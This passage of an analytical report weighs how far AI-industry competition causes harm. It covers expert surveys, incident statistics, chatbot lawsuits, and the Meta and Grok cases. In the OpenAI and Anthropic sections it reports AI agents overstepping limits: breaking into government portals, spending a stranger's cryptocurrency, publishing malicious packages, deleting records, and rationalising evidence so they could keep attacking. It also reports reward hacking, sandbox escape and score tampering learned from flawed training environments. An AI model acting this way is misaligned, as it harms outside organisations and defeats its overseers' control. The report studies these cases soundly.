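independent ones. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is 100/20.8, or about five. Adding another thousand experts would barely help, since the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is exactly five. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI experts, but theirs is a small field in which people read much the same work.

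The Delphi method probably raises that correlation by showing experts one another's answers, though this also corrects misunderstandings and lets them learn from better arguments. The study's 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics, 12.0% to 21.6%, reflects how much the experts' answers varied and doesn't account for a mistake they all share.

The experts' concern is also not wholly independent evidence, because it overlaps with the economic theory discussed earlier. Saeri and colleagues cite Armstrong and colleagues' race model to explain why competition discourages precaution. Saeri's co-authors, many of whom served on the panel, include The Anh Han, who helped develop the evolutionary race models.

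The wording of a survey question can matter as much as the number of respondents. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. When the question asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI and this causing such an outcome, the median was 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different random groups answered the two questions, so chance may explain some of the gap, but the inconsistency is a reason not to treat any such estimate as precise.

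The agreement among experts in the Delphi study shows that concern about competition extends well beyond activists and disgruntled employees. The experts answered before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they weren't reacting to either event. But most of them could not provide the kind of fact that Leike reported about his team's computing power, because they had never worked on a frontier developer's safety team.

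## What harm has occurred, and how much of it traces to competition

The experts in the Delphi study estimated what competition might do by 2030. Harm that has already happened is firmer evidence, but nobody keeps a complete record of it. Databases, companies, courts and public agencies each record part of it and count different things.

### How each source counts

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. One entry, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), covers OpenAI's statement that its coming models could help people break into computer systems. No one was harmed, but the OECD logged the statement because the models could plausibly lead to serious harm. The monitor is useful for finding cases, but its total rises whenever companies issue more warnings or journalists write more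 about AI.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 of them from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for more cases because it reports more of them, so these counts are not a reliable comparison of how often each company's agents misbehave. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

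The European Union's code of practice requires developers to tell regulators about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and about serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Some of these reports never reach the public. The code does not cover an agent that misbehaves without breaching security or doing measurable harm.

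*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven ways in which reporting systems differ, including who submits reports, whether anyone enforces the duty to report, and whether near misses count. Totals from two systems are therefore rarely comparable, even when they match. For example, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. UK government testers also identified 19 events in one of their own evaluations, but OpenAI reports that only two of those events involved its model.

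### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of reported incidents can rise because more people use AI, because people report more of what goes wrong, or because the systems have become more dangerous. The table gives an invented example.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 1.25 billion |
| Reported incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Reported incidents per million users | 0.40 | 0.32 |

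Incidents can double while the rate per user falls by a fifth. The rate is usually a fairer measure of how careful a company is, but the total better measures the burden on everyone else. Neither accounts for severity, so a disaster and a rude answer each count as one incident.

Better reporting can also make the number of reported incidents rise while the true number falls. If incidents fell from 1,000 to 800 between the first year and the second, but the share that people reported rose from 20% to 50%, the reported number would double from 200 to 400.

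The incident rate also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. One case involved four test runs, so there were six runs in total, or about one in 23,500. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, and then widened its search to 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The first rate is more informative, because a model that could not reach the internet could not have attacked anyone on it.

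### Lawsuits over chatbots

Tracing a harm to competition requires showing that the product contributed to the harm, that a decision by the company made it more likely, and that the company would have decided differently without rivals. Courts seldom need to decide the third point, and in the chatbot cases they have barely begun to consider the first. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app maker, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by October 25, 2026.

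The most important ruling so far came in a Florida lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought after the death of her 14-year-old son against the companion service Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not legally a product. In May 2025 the judge dropped Alphabet from the case and dismissed one claim, but let the rest proceed. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than about ideas it expressed.

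That ruling decided what Garcia could try to prove, but the parties settled before she had to prove it. Her case and three other families' suits against the same defendants ended for good in October 2026, hers on October 15. The court file doesn't give the terms of her settlement. A settlement alone is poor evidence of what caused a death, because companies settle weak cases to avoid the expense as well as strong ones to avoid a verdict.

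Character.AI filed for bankruptcy three days before the Garcia case ended. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had faced both the lawsuits and serious trouble earning revenue. Its collapse is a warning to other companies, but a bankrupt firm may be unable to fully compensate the next family that sues.

The newer suits target OpenAI and make the commercial argument more directly. Florida sued in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. The states accuse OpenAI of advertising a harmful product as safe, using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking, and moving from one model to the next without enough safety testing (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Proving all this would establish most of the argument that commercial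 pressure leads to harm.

So far these are only allegations. The eight states coordinated, share the same lawyers and use long identical passages, so their suits are not independent pieces of evidence. The suits also rely partly on facts that were already public, such as OpenAI's failure to deliver the computing power it had promised for safety research. The charge about flattery is plausible, given OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

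Families and individual users have also sued. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, announced three new cases in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so some people who come to harm will have used it beforehand, even if it had no effect on them. The chatbot's replies and what users did next are much better evidence of its effect than the fact that they used it.

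A woman suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court could accept this defence without examining how well OpenAI had tested the model.

### What Meta's internal messages reveal

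Lawsuits can be valuable even without a verdict because they force companies to hand over documents. In January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general filed internal Meta messages in a case about child safety on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to companion chatbots that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

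The messages date from early 2024, around the time Meta released the chatbots. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a longer version of the story, quotes several of them. Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18. An employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls to let parents turn the chatbots off, but the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of the product.

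Meta says the state picked documents that give a false impression. The filing contains no message that Zuckerberg wrote himself, and some of the messages support the company. According to one, he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-age characters for romance.

Even so, this is better evidence than most of what outsiders have about any AI company, because safety staff recommended a specific protection, managers rejected it, and colleagues recorded the disagreement at the time. It is less clear that the reason was commercial. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg argued for "general principles of choice and non-censorship" and for fewer restrictions than staff had proposed. None of the quoted messages mentions a competitor. Wanting to make the chatbots popular would explain the decision well, but so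 would a sincere dislike of censorship.

Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026 until it had a new version ready. Journalists had already reported on the chatbots' sexual role-play and on Meta's written guidelines, which had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called that passage an error.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

The Grok scandal is the clearest case of a commercial choice that harmed people outside the company. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into the social network X. Anyone with an account could then alter a photograph of a real person, and users soon asked Grok to undress women in photographs.

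The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, or about three every second. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Not every sexualised image depicts a real person who objected, so the 3 million figure isn't a count of victims. Computer Weekly reported that an AI Forensics study, based on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, found that 53% of the images it examined showed people in "minimal attire". One sample can't confirm the total, but it suggests that such pictures were a normal use of the tool.

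The main evidence about motive comes from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, who interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. Their sources said Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular and promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. The company loosened its limits on sexual material as part of this effort. One of its animated companions had instructions to expect users' "undivided adoration" and to act jealous.

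Safety staff at X had also repeatedly warned management that the tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. At xAI, the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at some rivals. Herald Business reports that the team had about six members in late 2025 and has since shrunk. The two counts may cover different dates or jobs, but either would be very small for a frontier developer.

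Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had produced, and that Grok refuses illegal requests. He and xAI did not answer the *Post*'s questions. X later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes, but only where such images are illegal.

Competition probably contributed to this harm. Musk was bothered that Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps. During the scandal it climbed into the top ten, and its average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and xAI's conduct fits that pattern. But most large AI companies faced the same competition and had still placed strict limits on sexual images, and Musk had wanted Grok to be edgy from the start. Competition gave xAI a reason to seek attention,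 and Musk's taste seems to have influenced how it did so.

Any penalty remains uncertain. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. It can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, but in February it said in reply to an information request that it had issued no notice of a violation to X or xAI. California's attorney general and the European Commission also opened investigations.

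### The 19 cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's published cases concern agents that did things their developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. The cases run from January to October 6, 2026, and most date from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI discovered or disclosed most of them months later. Much of the autumn rise in cases, when counted by publication date, came from a change in reporting. The September cases were the first published under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

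One AI agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to finish a task, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In June an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" ("Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", Information Age, November 2026).

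The published explanations are mostly technical. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader that misses a cheat rewards it. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's answers correct even though the agent had broken in to get them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that rewards of this kind probably also explain the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists cheating for reward among the causes. Nobody has a reliable way to prevent this, so even a company with no competitors would face it.

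A company without competitors might still have contained the damage better. After the incidents, OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of that work. It could have done both earlier. OpenAI may have waited to save money and time, since monitoring is expensive and the restrictions slow research, or it may have failed to see the danger. Its public reports don't show which.

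OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach is a separate problem. The agent's behaviour may have been hard to predict, but once the company knew about it, telling the Australian government did not depend on solving a technical problem. Without knowing when OpenAI's staff first recognised the breach, we cannot tell how much of the delay was due to slow detection and how much to reluctance.

### The four break-ins by Claude models

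All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told each model that it had no internet access and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. The partner had misconfigured the environment, so the models could reach the internet. The models were also running without the usual safeguards, because the tests were meant to measure their full hacking ability.

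Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 treated a real company as the fictional target with the same name, copied its users' data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it found no way to abandon its task.

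Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, but withdrew that explanation in September. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An ordinary set-up mistake made the harm possible, but an unsolved problem with the models' behaviour led them to cause it.

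The best evidence that haste contributed is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Models learn by practising in *training environments*, which are simulated tasks with scored results. By the spring of 2026, the company was making these "faster than our systems could vet them". Some were impossible to solve honestly, and others rewarded cheating. In April Anthropic stopped changing them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. Even afterwards, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automated checks.

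Anthropic trained a model on 80 faulty environments to find out whether such flaws matter. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before that training nor the company's public models behaved nearly as badly. So careless training can produce dangerous behaviour, and fast production makes carelessness more likely.

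This does not show that haste caused these four incidents. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments played some part, but it could not find a single root cause. The kind of self-serving reasoning it saw in Mythos 5 did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments did not directly teach it. The company also does not mention rivals as the reason it was making environments so quickly.

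The same document also describes precautions Anthropic took before the incidents became public, which slowed its own development work. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. In February it had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of cheating. But Anthropic overlooked outside partners' tests in these efforts, and relied on a single layer of protection there.

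Two facts weaken the case for blaming competition. The incidents arose from safety testing, so a company that skipped such tests to save time would have had none to report. And the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't compete for customers, had a similar accident when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test with the safeguards off. Inexperience with agents this capable explains these accidents at least as well as commercial pressure does. But the institute did not build the model, so its accident doesn't rule out commercial pressure as an influence on the training that produced the behaviour.

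### Criminals with AI tools

The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026 probably did more harm to people outside the AI laboratories than all the laboratories' accidents combined, and the direct cause of that harm was crime. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (CyberScoop, November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and it said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

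Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring ("Double Trouble", Nippon.com, November 2026). At that pace, a 30-day month would bring about 1,550 reports, nearly eight times as many. The count is not limited to breaches involving AI, although many are thought to involve it. A single attack on a shared supplier can also lead many organisations to file reports.

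Newsweek reported in "FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks" (December 2026) that the FBI also warned on December 5 of campaigns using AI against critical infrastructure around the world. An official warning is good evidence that an agency has seen a threat, but it doesn't show how common such attacks are, and agencies may issue more warnings because they have started looking for AI.

Competition may have contributed indirectly by making capable models cheap. Developers lower prices and publish model weights partly to win users from one another, and criminals benefit too. A company can argue that attackers would have used a rival's model anyway, but the industry as a whole may still have made attacks easier. The victims' poor security was also a cause, and they could have fixed it without any change in the AI industry.

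### Why single cases can't give the share

Judging incidents one at a time tends to understate the effect of competition. Suppose 10,000 runs of AI agents would lead to 20 break-ins if developers took all the time they wanted, and to 30 if they hurried to keep up with rivals. Competition would then account for ten of the 30, or a third. An investigator who studied every case would find a technical fault each time, but could not tell which ten would not have happened without competition. Similarly, smoking causes a large share of heart disease, but a doctor often can't say whether it caused a particular patient's heart attack.

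To estimate the share of harm caused by competition, researchers would have to compare incident rates under stronger and weaker competition, using similar models and the same reporting standard. They could check, for example, whether products released soon after a rival's launch cause more incidents than others. Companies hold most of the data needed. Without it, researchers can roughly rank the cases by competition's influence but can't give a percentage. Competition probably influenced the Grok images most. At Meta, a wish for popularity is a plausible motive, though the messages don't prove it. Haste may have made an unsolved problem worse in the agent incidents, while the cyberattacks depended mainly on people who chose to commit crimes.

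### The benefits on the other side

AI also prevents harm, so a list of harms cannot by itself establish that the industry is heading in a harmful direction. Some of the best evidence of a benefit comes from breast cancer screening. "Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening" (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women that compared AI-supported screening with the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms.

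Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial has not shown that fewer women died. Still, its evidence is stronger than any available on the harms, because women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening. There is no similar comparison group for people who confided in a chatbot.

The benefits of everyday use are also easier to miss than the harms. If a chatbot persuades someone to see a doctor in time, there is no lawsuit and seldom a news story. Some harms are missed too, since many women whose photographs Grok altered may never find out. Adding up the known cases would therefore compare two incomplete lists. It also would not settle how to weigh early diagnoses from better screening against altered photographs, when the two mostly affect different women.

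The trial provides little evidence on whether frontier developers need to hurry. It tested software that reads mammograms, and hospitals can adopt that software whether or not OpenAI and Anthropic delay their next general-purpose models. A benefit would count in favour of racing only if it depended on those models and arrived sooner because the companies compete. Faster drug discovery might one day meet that test, and a year's delay would then cause more deaths. The harms would need the same scrutiny, since better age checks for companion chatbots or limits on editing photographs would not have delayed any medical advance.
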